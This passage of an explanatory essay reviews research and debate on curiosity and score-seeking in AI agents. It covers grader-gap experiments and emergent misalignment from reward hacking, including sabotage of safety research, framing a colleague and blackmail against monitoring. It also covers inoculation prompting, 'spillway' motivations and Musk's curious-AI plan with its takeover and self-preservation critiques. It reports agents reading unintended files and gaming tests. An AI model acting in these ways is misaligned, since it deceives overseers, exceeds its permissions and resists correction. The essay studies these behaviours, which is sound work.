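The agent doesn't have to change the model's weights to meet these conditions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system can keep its predictions as written hypotheses, and cite WorldLLM, which does this and meets the first four conditions. They also accept that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills up, which could satisfy the first two. But they point out that agents often fail to use what they come across, as Engländer and colleagues found in 2026.

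Amayuelas and colleagues don't discuss the island agents, but those agents are a good test of their argument because they could write down what they learned. They also come closest to meeting the fourth condition. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing this condition by clearing an agent's context but keeping its stored files, and then clearing both. The island agents' hourly resets cleared only the context, and the agents with empty notebooks show roughly what happens when both are cleared. The main difference is that Cloos and colleagues measured success at tasks, whereas the proposed test measures the accuracy of predictions.

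Agent 9 seems to have met the first three conditions at least once. After a block it threw in mid-jump went surprisingly high, it proposed that a block takes on the thrower's speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, so the agent tried it. The block reached a height of 8.07, compared with 8.77 from the ground, and the agent recorded the rule. It behaved much like the second agent in the example of the new material. The island agents didn't always reason so well. One concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, though the simulator has no air.

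The third condition is generally the hardest to establish. The proposed test is to offer an agent two equally useful actions, see whether it prefers the more informative one, and check that this preference disappears when researchers switch off whatever rewards learning. The island agents have no separate reward for learning that researchers could switch off. For systems like this, whose workings are hidden inside a model, Amayuelas and colleagues' rule is to treat curiosity as undemonstrated rather than absent.

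Agent 12 fits their criticism much better. Its figures were always new, but by the twentieth it was presumably learning very little about the island, so a reward for learning progress would have given it almost nothing. They also object that stored notes usually change how an agent acts on its beliefs without changing what it investigates next. Agent 12's notes did affect what it investigated, but only by keeping it away from the hills, where it had the most left to learn.

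On the fifth condition, nobody gave the agents a question, and they found plenty to look into. The researchers built the island and hid one discovery in it, but they didn't plan the discovery about throwing. Taken together, the evidence suggests it is too sweeping to say that agents only sample. Some of what the island agents did was investigation, though much more of it was variety for its own sake.

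### Interest and assigned work

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, also deny that today's agents have intrinsic motivation, but for a different reason. They argue that agents only respond to outside inputs, and that a bonus for novelty doesn't change this. The bonus pushes an agent towards solutions with some desirable feature, such as covering unexplored ground, which they call a synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. A person with a real interest might also change the task to make it more enjoyable.

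Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that people should want agents to have genuine intrinsic motivation. A task can be enjoyable but useless, and an agent that follows its own interests could drift away from what people ask for and perhaps out of their control. For example, an analyst fascinated by seasonal patterns might respond to a request for last month's sales by writing about those patterns instead. They would prefer agents to use the synthetic version to find more varied solutions to the problems people give them.

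Their distinction depends partly on the agent's subjective experience, because they link interest to consciousness, which no experiment described here can detect. The practical risk to the user depends on how strongly the agent prefers novelty to the task, whether or not the agent is conscious. OpenAI's Pong player, for example, had only a synthetic bonus, and it still prolonged rallies instead of winning them.

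The island study includes a small example of unintended exploration. In early runs, before the researchers sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the island's source code. Others came across parallel runs of the experiment and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it might be testing.

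These agents had no score to improve, so they can't have been score-seeking (choosing actions because of how someone would grade them). They may have sought the source code out of curiosity, or because it would help them act on the island. Either way, an agent that was free to choose its actions looked into files the researchers hadn't intended it to see. Cloos and colleagues conclude that agents should play only in monitored environments built for play, and should follow instructions strictly elsewhere.

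The tests showed little sign that 30 hours of play had made the agents worse at following instructions. The agents that had played mostly did better than new ones. But each test set a single goal on an island these agents had already explored thoroughly, so they had little reason to wander off. A harder test would give an agent a dull job, such as sorting the cubes by position for an hour, and put something it had never seen at the other end of the island.

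## Experiments on language models that work for the score

The agents on the island had no score, but developers train most language models on one. If a model has come to work for its score as a student works for grades, its behaviour should change when it learns that the examiner wants something different. Researchers can test this more cleanly with models than with students, because they can make two copies of a model and teach them opposite things about the examiner.

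### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward-seeking. Someone asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. The request also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

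Planting notes like this is an unreliable way to measure score-seeking. A capable model may recognise the note as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed through training. Their method has four steps:

1. They pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a list comprehension, a more compact form.
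2. They train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbook passages in which graders reward list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
3. They train a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare the results.

The measure is

grader gap = share of list comprehensions when graders prefer them − share when the leadership prefers them

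If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The conflict matters because a model that had read only about graders might use list comprehensions because it assumed users like them too.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small. So training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to every authority it read about.

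They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believed graders reward finishing the task | Believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late model looks more honest than the early one, even though it is more score-seeking. It would therefore have scored better on a safety test that it believed was grading honesty.

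To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tasks. One of them, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had not picked up hacking as strongly.

These models resemble the students in Graham's essay who study whatever the professor is likely to ask. But the gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It could seek approval for its own sake, or because a low score might lead developers to change it. Score-seeking also differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a score-seeking model may work honestly when that earns the highest score.

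### From faked tests to other misconduct

Graham also suspected that people who learn to game one test go on to game others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in language models in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to fake success on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit before any tests ran, which counted as a pass.

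According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), once the model had learned to cheat, it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although the training had rewarded only passing the tests.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. They then put it in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if a human colleague broke the rules, and it could invent evidence that he had. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse in these situations than models trained on the same problems without the loopholes.

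Other experiments have found less misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack fairly reliably, but their other misconduct was inconsistent. One small model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, yet its average rate of misconduct across all the tests was 12.8%. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed when the researchers described the hacks in its prompt.

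They suggest that a model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. This resembles Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer what they are like from what they have done. It could also explain the inconsistent results, since a model would draw this conclusion only if it already associated hacking with wrongdoing and had a fairly stable picture of itself. Golechha and colleagues suspect that many open models lack that association, a stable self-picture, or both.

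### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If a model's cheating spreads to its other behaviour because of what cheating implies about the model, giving it permission to cheat might prevent the spread. In inoculation prompting, researchers train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on models trained to imitate flawed examples. Some of the examples were programs written to pass particular tests without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the models still learned to code but learned to cheat much less. The researchers think this works because a model that already cheats on request doesn't have to become more inclined to cheat in general. Instructions that made the model cheat more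 before this training were usually better at preventing it from learning to cheat, which fits their explanation.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same idea in reinforcement learning. Their model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to much misconduct of other kinds. Jose and Stastny found the same with an instruction that told the model its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. Models trained this way hacked, but did about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to hack.

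Inoculation can also reduce the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no clear benefit when they tried several instructions on one small model, and on two of their tests the worst misconduct came from models that had received inoculation prompts.

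Psychologists have also found that the meaning of a reward can matter as much as the reward itself. For example, praise raised people's interest only if its wording wasn't controlling. Inoculation likewise keeps the reward the same and changes the instructions given with it.

However, the psychologists were measuring interest, and nobody has checked whether an inoculated model is more interested in coding. The models may also have learned only to hack when a certain instruction is present. A child told to bluff in a card game usually understands why bluffing is acceptable there, but a model could get the same protection from the instruction without understanding anything about permission.

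One of Jose and Stastny's experiments makes the comparison with people look even weaker. Before a model learned to hack, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Despite these stated views, once it learned to hack, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If the meaning of the behaviour were what mattered, the documents should have protected the model at least as well as one line in a prompt. Jose and Stastny suspect that they instead strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour.

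### Rules with reasons and rules without

Anthropic and other developers write constitutions, documents that describe how a model should behave, and train models to follow them. Ryan and Deci's account of internalisation suggests that a rule should be more likely to be followed under pressure if it comes with a reason. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model.

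The experiment used constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. It included the last two because they are easy to measure. In the "assigned" version, the rules applied because they were in the constitution. In the "value-grounded" version, favouring America was the reason for the other four rules. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

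The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them. When asked why they had recommended an American company, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America.

The researchers then trained both models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured hacking on new problems whose tests contradicted the task, so any program that passed must have cheated. For comparison, they gave each model the same amount of training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which they hadn't deliberately made hackable.

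| Constitution | Hacking rate after ordinary coding training | Hacking rate after training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

The original model, which had no constitution, went from 3% to 38% under the training that rewarded hacking.

Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the gap between the assigned-rules model's 52% and the value-grounded model's 13% is no larger than the variation between repeat runs, so it is not strong support for giving reasons. They trained only one model on each constitution. They also discarded a faulty run of the assigned-rules model, and the number of hacks they report implies that its 52% is an average of two runs. After ordinary coding training, the value-grounded model hacked more than the assigned-rules model.

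Another of their experiments rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The reasons again made little difference. By the end, the models with constitutions argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". These arguments look like attempts to get round the rules rather than signs that the models held them as values.

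The rules had some effect where training hadn't rewarded breaking them. In one set of written tasks, the prompt revealed how the answer would be scored, for instance by counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. Even after learning to hack coding tasks, the models with constitutions gamed these written tasks about half as often as the original model.

This only loosely resembles internalisation. Deci's 1994 experiment gave people a meaningful reason and some choice, whereas the models had no choice, and patriotism is an odd reason not to fake a test. Later training also tended to weaken the preference for America but left the preference for cheeses mostly intact, so the value was less durable than one of the rules it was supposed to support. A fairer test would base the rule against cheating on an aim that cheating defeats, such as wanting the user's program to work.

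Two other studies from 2026 are more encouraging. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that models twisted their rules less often when they had learned the values behind those rules, and Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped it carry over to new situations. But neither study then rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

### The missing experiment on interest

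Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model cheats less on a task that interests it. The closest experiment, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), varied the pressure on the model. Five models played three puzzle games that they could win by exploiting a bug or finding a hidden solution. Some prompts only told the model to win, while others promised reward and punishment or warned that the model would be replaced if it failed. Prompts also varied in whether they told the model to follow the rules or explicitly forbade hacking. Both kinds of wording mattered less than the researchers had expected, and models sometimes hacked even when the prompt forbade it.

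Nahum and colleagues measured motivation but not cheating. Their results for a small Mistral model slightly resemble the undermining effect, although they never withdrew the money. When promised money, the model rated its own motivation higher before a task (85, compared with 81 without the promise) but lower afterwards (82, compared with 86). Its work was also slightly worse.

Researchers could combine the two designs. They could find pairs of equally difficult coding tasks in which a model reliably picks one over the other, put the same loophole in both, and count how often the model uses it in each. If interest protects against cheating, the model should cheat less on the tasks it picks. The link between wanting to learn and cheating was weak among students, so the experiment would need many tasks.

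### Tests that the model takes for its own benefit

A contributor to an online AI safety forum suggested that developers present tests to a model as a way to find gaps in its own knowledge, instead of as a judgment on it. Someone who takes a practice exam to decide which chapters to reread gains nothing by copying the answers. The contributor compared this to a child who studies biology to help future patients. In Ryan and Deci's terms, the child identifies with the reason for studying biology rather than being interested in biology itself.

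If copied answers earn points, training will make copying more common, whatever the prompt says about the purpose of the test. Khursheed and colleagues' models had a rule against gaming evaluations and learned to game them anyway. It is also unclear what a model would do with the knowledge that it is bad at geometry, because the algorithm, not the model, determines what changes during training.

The suggestion makes more sense for an agent that can choose what to practise. A developer could leave the diagnostic test unscored and reward the agent for later improvement on questions it can't see, much as in Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit. An agent that copied answers on the diagnostic test would then practise the wrong things and earn less reward. No one seems to have tried this with a language model.

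A desire for information would not necessarily replace a desire for the score. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation. It reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Giving the model its score in advance

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes the opposite, that flawed training will probably make models want something unintended. It proposes that developers try to ensure that what the models want is harmless and easy to provide. The name comes from the channel that lets excess water escape from a dam before the pressure damages it.

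The proposal is to teach a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to want a high score on its current task and nothing else. When the model exploits flaws in the scoring during training, the training should strengthen this limited desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. Once the model is in use, developers tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does.

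Suppose a coding agent can't solve a problem honestly, and would score 1 by faking the tests and 0 by admitting failure. If it is working for the score, it gains a point by faking. If it would score 1 either way, faking gains it nothing, and even a weak desire to help the user is enough to make it admit failure.

For this to work, the model has to believe the promise. It also has to be hacking because it wants the score, since a model that fakes tests out of habit will keep faking them however many points it has. And it needs to have kept some desire to help, because that desire should guide it once the score no longer matters.

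*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first attempt with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that wants a score of 1 but no more. They also trained it on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 hadn't yet been promised its score and chose to hack. Reinforcement learning followed, on coding problems where one test was wrong. Finally they promised the model its score and counted how often it hacked new problems. They compared this with inoculation prompts:

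| Method | Approximate hacking rate in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that didn't explain how to hack | 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that explained how to hack | 0% |

The spillway did much better than general permission to hack. But the comparison favours it, because the models with inoculation prompts got no preparatory training. The 200 examples also used the same hack that the model would later learn, and developers can't usually predict which hack that will be. The final test used only ten held-back problems, so the percentages are rough.

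It is also doubtful that the model acquired the intended desire. When it hadn't been promised a score, it hacked even simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. A model that wanted the score would have had no reason to do that. It may have learned to hack when its prompt described it as unsatisfied and to stop when the prompt described it as satisfied, like the inoculated models that hacked only when told to.

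Limiting the available reward doesn't seem to be enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested reinforcement-learning agents whose reward stopped accumulating once they had enough. In both settings, the agents still learned to trigger the reward without doing the task. But they had to obtain their reward, whereas the spillway gives the model its score without requiring it to do anything.

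In the human experiments, rewards that weren't tied to the task did little to reduce interest, which is some support for awarding a score with no conditions. But Deci's students were already interested in puzzles, whereas a model that has learned to solve problems only for points may have little reason to try once it has them. Redwood Research acknowledges that a satisfied model might stop retrying hard problems. Developers could offer a small bonus for good work, but that would bring back some of the incentive to cheat.

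Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a broader argument by comparing AI models to dogs. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but it has a reason to wander off if there is spilled food the trainer can't see. Similarly, a model with unsatisfied preferences has a reason to pursue them when developers ask it for research they can't check, so the paper argues that developers would do better to satisfy those preferences first.

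Finding out what a model wants may be difficult. When the essay's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 charitable donations, it generally denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation, with another $5 if it completed the task.

Satisfying one desire can also give more influence to another. The essay describes a hypothetical model whose motivation is 90% a desire for the score, which is easy to satisfy, and 10% a more ambitious goal that conflicts with its developers' aims. Once it has the score, the ambitious goal directs nearly all of its behaviour. It would still be more cautious than a model with only the ambitious goal, because the developers would take the score away if they caught it misbehaving.

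## Arguments over whether a powerful curious AI would be safer

Redwood Research's spillway works only while developers control the score. If an AI became too powerful for anyone to control, people's safety would depend on its goals. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, argues that its goal should be to understand the universe, because it would then find people too interesting to destroy.

### The case for maximal curiosity

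Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes Musk as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting, even combined, than humanity. He gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk*. The argument comes to this:

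1. The AI wants to understand the universe more than it wants anything else.
2. People, and whatever their civilisation becomes, are among the most interesting things in the universe.
3. By destroying people, the AI would lose the chance to see how they develop and would gain very little.
4. Therefore the AI would keep humanity alive and let it develop.

Musk argues that the AI would gain little by eliminating people, asking how many extra robots or solar cells it could get by doing so. All living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so their bodies would be worth almost nothing as raw material, but the land and energy they use would be worth more.

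A contributor to an AI safety forum suggested that a curious AI might find people more interesting than rocks, because an agent that wants to learn as fast as possible should value complex systems that it can't yet predict. It would soon learn all it could from a rock, but living things keep changing, and intelligent ones change in more complicated ways. Such an agent might therefore avoid destroying life, and might even create more of it. The contributor didn't think this was enough to make an AI safe, because the AI might be curious about what happens when it pokes people, or might kill them before discovering that they were interesting.

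Schmidhuber has long made a similar prediction. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that as long as AIs didn't understand life and civilisation, they would be fascinated by people.

Musk calls curiosity the best goal he can think of for AI, given that he expects people to lose control of AI whatever they do. He doesn't claim to be certain that a curious AI would be safer.

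### Fruit flies and chimpanzees

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that curiosity about people wouldn't necessarily make an AI treat them well, since scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. A curious AI might want to know how people suffer as well as how they flourish. It could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison, or keep everyone in tanks.

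Musk's best reply came when his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, observed that people study the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected areas instead. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a later interview, repeats the comparison and adds that a superintelligent AI would observe people from a distance. Captivity changes how animals behave, and an AI that wanted to know where civilisation was heading would likewise learn less if it kept interfering.

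But scientists have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, because some questions are easier to answer there. Laws and concern for the animals limit those experiments, and people set up reserves partly because they value chimpanzees for their own sake. Curiosity alone wouldn't give an AI these reasons for restraint. The comparison therefore suggests that a curious AI would be safer if it also cared about people.

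### When the AI has learned enough

Interest can also run out. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened and went back to less pleasant experiments. Schmidhuber agrees, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone does with things they understand.

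A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that watching humanity would teach an AI 100 units in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while using the Earth for physics experiments would teach it a steady 1 unit per century. Watching humanity would teach it about 1.6 units in the seventh century but only 0.8 in the eighth. An AI that always chose the more informative option would keep people for seven centuries and then use the Earth for experiments.

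One reply is that people would keep inventing things, so the amount left to learn need not shrink. But whether their inventions would seem new depends on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that keeps designing aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them, but an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise find nothing new in human culture, in which case people would become less safe as the AI became more intelligent.

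Schmidhuber expects bored AIs to leave instead of doing harm. Space has about a billion times more sunlight than Earth, he says, so they would move there and take an interest in each other. He compares people to frogs, which survive although people are much cleverer. But he accepts that people have accidentally exterminated many species. People usually did so because they wanted the land, and an AI that needed materials for a large experiment might take them from Earth first.

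### Cheaper sources of interest

An AI could want to learn about people without needing many of them alive. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations. If crude simulations taught it enough, it would have no reason to run detailed ones. After studying humans for a thousand years, it might also replace them with another intelligent species, such as lizard-people.

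Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument against Schmidhuber in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Schmidhuber's theory rewards an agent for finding simpler explanations of what it has observed. They argue that a machine could provide such explanations faster than science and art do.

At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky put the following objection to Schmidhuber. Suppose a device uses a secret 100-bit number, called a seed, to print a million binary digits that look random. The AI needs a million bits to store them. The device then reveals the seed, and the AI can replace the record with the seed and the short program that produces the digits. This saves about 999,900 bits, and the AI can build another device and do the same again.

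Someone could reply that Musk wants an AI to understand the real universe, and a machine for printing digits reveals nothing about it. That is a good answer to the seed device, but it doesn't rule out simulations built from accurate scans of real people. The reply also requires developers to give the AI exactly the right kind of curiosity.

Patel also asked why an AI would prefer people to whatever more interesting thing it could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, so a few more identical robots would be worth less than humanity. But an AI that valued variety might prefer a million different kinds of robot, or a million altered kinds of human, to people as they are.

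### Training the wrong kind of curiosity

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train a maximally curious AI. Suppose developers reward every action that looks curious. The AI learns to uncover Mayan ruins in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons, and it passes every test. But it may have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could get that certainty by emptying the solar system. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because children make the world harder to know.

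This is the problem of several goals fitting the same training, and Alexander accepts that it affects every AI company. He gives three reasons why it would be worse for xAI:

- Companies can test obedience on today's office work, but that work gives them less practice with curiosity.
- People may need a slightly superhuman AI to help make later systems safe, and a curious one might prefer to study insects.
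- An AI that learned something close to good curiosity, but not quite right, might want to experiment on people.

The first of these has weakened since 2023. The agents on Cloos and colleagues' island explored for 30 hours, so researchers can now study something like curiosity in language models before anyone builds a superintelligent one. Language models also learn from human writing what people find interesting, so they are less likely to confuse curiosity with a wish for an empty solar system. However, as Zhang and colleagues warned about OMNI, a system that searches hard for whatever a model rates as interesting may find things that people would not find interesting.

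Human curiosity is hard to reduce to a formula because it depends on what people care about. Many people would rather hear about a neighbour's divorce than the structure of an atom. A boy may memorise facts about dinosaurs and ignore equally true facts in his chemistry book. One forum critic of Musk's plan concludes that deciding which truths are interesting is as hard as deciding which outcomes are good.

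Developers might avoid the formula by relying on what a model has learned about curiosity from human writing. The same writing contains at least as much about kindness, so a model that can learn human curiosity this way can presumably learn human kindness too. Developers who want people to survive could then aim for kindness directly.

Musk has two objections to teaching morality directly. Someone would have to choose whose morality to teach, and a model trained to be good might easily flip into its opposite, which is called the Waluigi effect after the video-game villain who is Luigi's counterpart. Alexander replies that there is little evidence for this effect. ChatGPT's training against Nazism, for example, seemed only to make it anti-Nazi. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that models could become broadly malicious, but only after training had rewarded them for cheating, not for being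 good. If training for a goal did risk producing its opposite, a curious AI might flip into one that preferred a sterile, predictable Earth.

### Honesty about physics and honesty with people

Musk expects a curious AI to be truthful, because nobody can understand the universe while holding false beliefs about it. He thinks it is dangerous to make an AI say things it doesn't believe. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious object without letting them learn about it, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies.

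Patel pointed out that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had excellent physicists, who must have cared about the truth in physics but helped dangerous governments. Musk answered that the physicists were trapped in those systems. Even so, their example shows that someone can seek the truth about nature without being safe to put in charge.

The two also discussed reward hacking. Patel described an AI that designs a rocket engine too complicated for people to check, and earns its reward by lying about having designed it properly. Musk said that reality is the best judge, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Testing the engine would catch a design that doesn't work, but not an AI that understands the engine and deceives people about what else it does. Ring and Orseau's argument has the same limit. Their knowledge-seeker has no reason to fake its observations, but it might deceive anyone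 who kept it from learning something it wanted to know.

Musk also proposed developing tools to trace a mistake or deception to its source inside the model. These tools would be useful whatever goals the AI had.

### Knowledge as a means

All these objections assume that a powerful AI would be curious for curiosity's sake. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably wouldn't be. An AI needs information to achieve almost anything, but it can work out which information is worth having:

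value of information = expected result of the best choice with the information − expected result of the best choice without it

Suppose an AI that cares only about money notices an odd patch of ground with a 10% chance of having treasure worth £1,000 underneath. Digging costs £200, so it would lose £100 on average, and without more information the AI would walk on and gain nothing. If a scan could reveal what is there, the AI would dig only if it saw treasure, for an average gain of 0.1 × £800 = £80, so the scan is worth £80 to it. The AI would therefore pay £20 for the scan despite having no interest in the ground, but it wouldn't pay £90, as a curious person might.

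Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even when nobody can estimate the benefit of exploring in advance, an AI could manage without curiosity by learning from experience which oddities tend to be worth checking. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. It could also explore at random because random exploration has been useful before. Novelty search beat searching directly for the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze, but an agent that wanted only to reach the exit could choose novelty search as a method.

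An agent that explores only as a means to some other goal will eventually stop exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying different recipes, then make the best one forever in all the other galaxies. It would have no reason to miss the variety, or to keep people around to provide it.

They also argue that an AI without curiosity wouldn't choose to acquire it. Similarly, a good chess player protects pawns when that helps to win, but wouldn't want a pill that made pawns lovable. They add that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

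This last claim is weaker because it conflicts with another of their examples. They describe an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to start wanting happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted knowledge above all would refuse to become indifferent to it. An AI is more likely to replace its curiosity when that curiosity is a habit that interferes with its other goals. So the argument counts against Musk's plan mainly if training fails to make curiosity the AI's main goal.

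Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, but they expect any resulting drives to differ from human curiosity. If they are right that most powerful AIs would seek knowledge only as a means to other goals, curiosity would neither protect people nor lead an AI to experiment on them, and people's safety would depend on those other goals.

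### Curiosity as one value among several

Few critics object to an AI having some curiosity. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal, but not a complete plan for safety. According to Huxiu's account of a December 2026 interview, Musk suggested another aim, which is to maximise the freedom of action of all humanity. This is a little like empowerment, but applied to people's options instead of the AI's.

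Developers could combine curiosity with other values by adding up scores for each or by setting limits on what the AI may do. Suppose an AI scores serious harm to a person as −1,000 and each unit of learning as 1. It would reject a harmful experiment that yielded 900 units of learning but carry out one that yielded 1,100. A rule against experimenting on people without their consent would forbid both. The AI would have to keep following the rule under pressure, though, and the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained to follow rules learned to generate arguments that the rules didn't apply.

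Some objections apply much less to an AI of this kind. If it cares about people or reliably obeys them, their safety doesn't depend on whether they remain interesting or whether simulating them would take fewer resources. But then the other values protect people, and curiosity adds little. Developers would also have more values to get right, and training could still produce the wrong ones, although a mistake about curiosity would do less damage if the other values limited it.

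Curiosity would also compete with what people want. A forum comment imagines an AI torn between rescuing a man from a fire and learning how people behave when they burn. Another contributor replied that a rescuer needs curiosity to consider every option. But an AI that wanted the man to live would have a reason to consider every option anyway, just as people read dull books to get something they want. The first commenter thinks developers will need a curiosity reward early in training, but could perhaps turn it off once the AI is intelligent enough to see when exploring is useful. Today's models generally scored low on Huang and colleagues' test of curiosity, so this conflict may be mild for now.

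The remaining disagreement is largely about control. Alexander would first build AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was curious from the start might not stop. Musk himself notes that nothing can understand the universe unless it exists, so a curious AI would have a reason to keep itself running, as the curious agents in Breakout did.

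Musk thinks it would be foolish to expect people to control AIs with a million times humanity's intelligence. If he is right, such AIs won't stay obedient, and what happens will depend on their own goals. But the flaws in curiosity would also do the most damage then, because nobody could correct them.

Even if one company builds a curious AI that wants to preserve people, that AI may have to compete with others that don't. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says that attempts to ensure all AIs are friendly seem doomed, because once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give such AIs their own goals, some of which will conflict with those of humans.

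### What a thought experiment can settle

The fruit fly and tank examples show that Musk's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because an AI could find people more interesting than anything else and still treat them terribly. One consistent example is enough to show this, however unlikely it is.

Imagining a bad outcome can't establish how likely it is, because that depends on what training produces, how quickly people become predictable to an AI and how much computing power detailed simulations need. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and vaporise the originals, but the vividness of this scenario doesn't make it more likely.

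Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking how an agent could get even more of what it wants. If a person can think of a way to do this that works better than keeping humans happy, a superintelligence probably won't settle for keeping them happy. Asking this question can rule out a hopeful prediction without showing what the AI would do instead.

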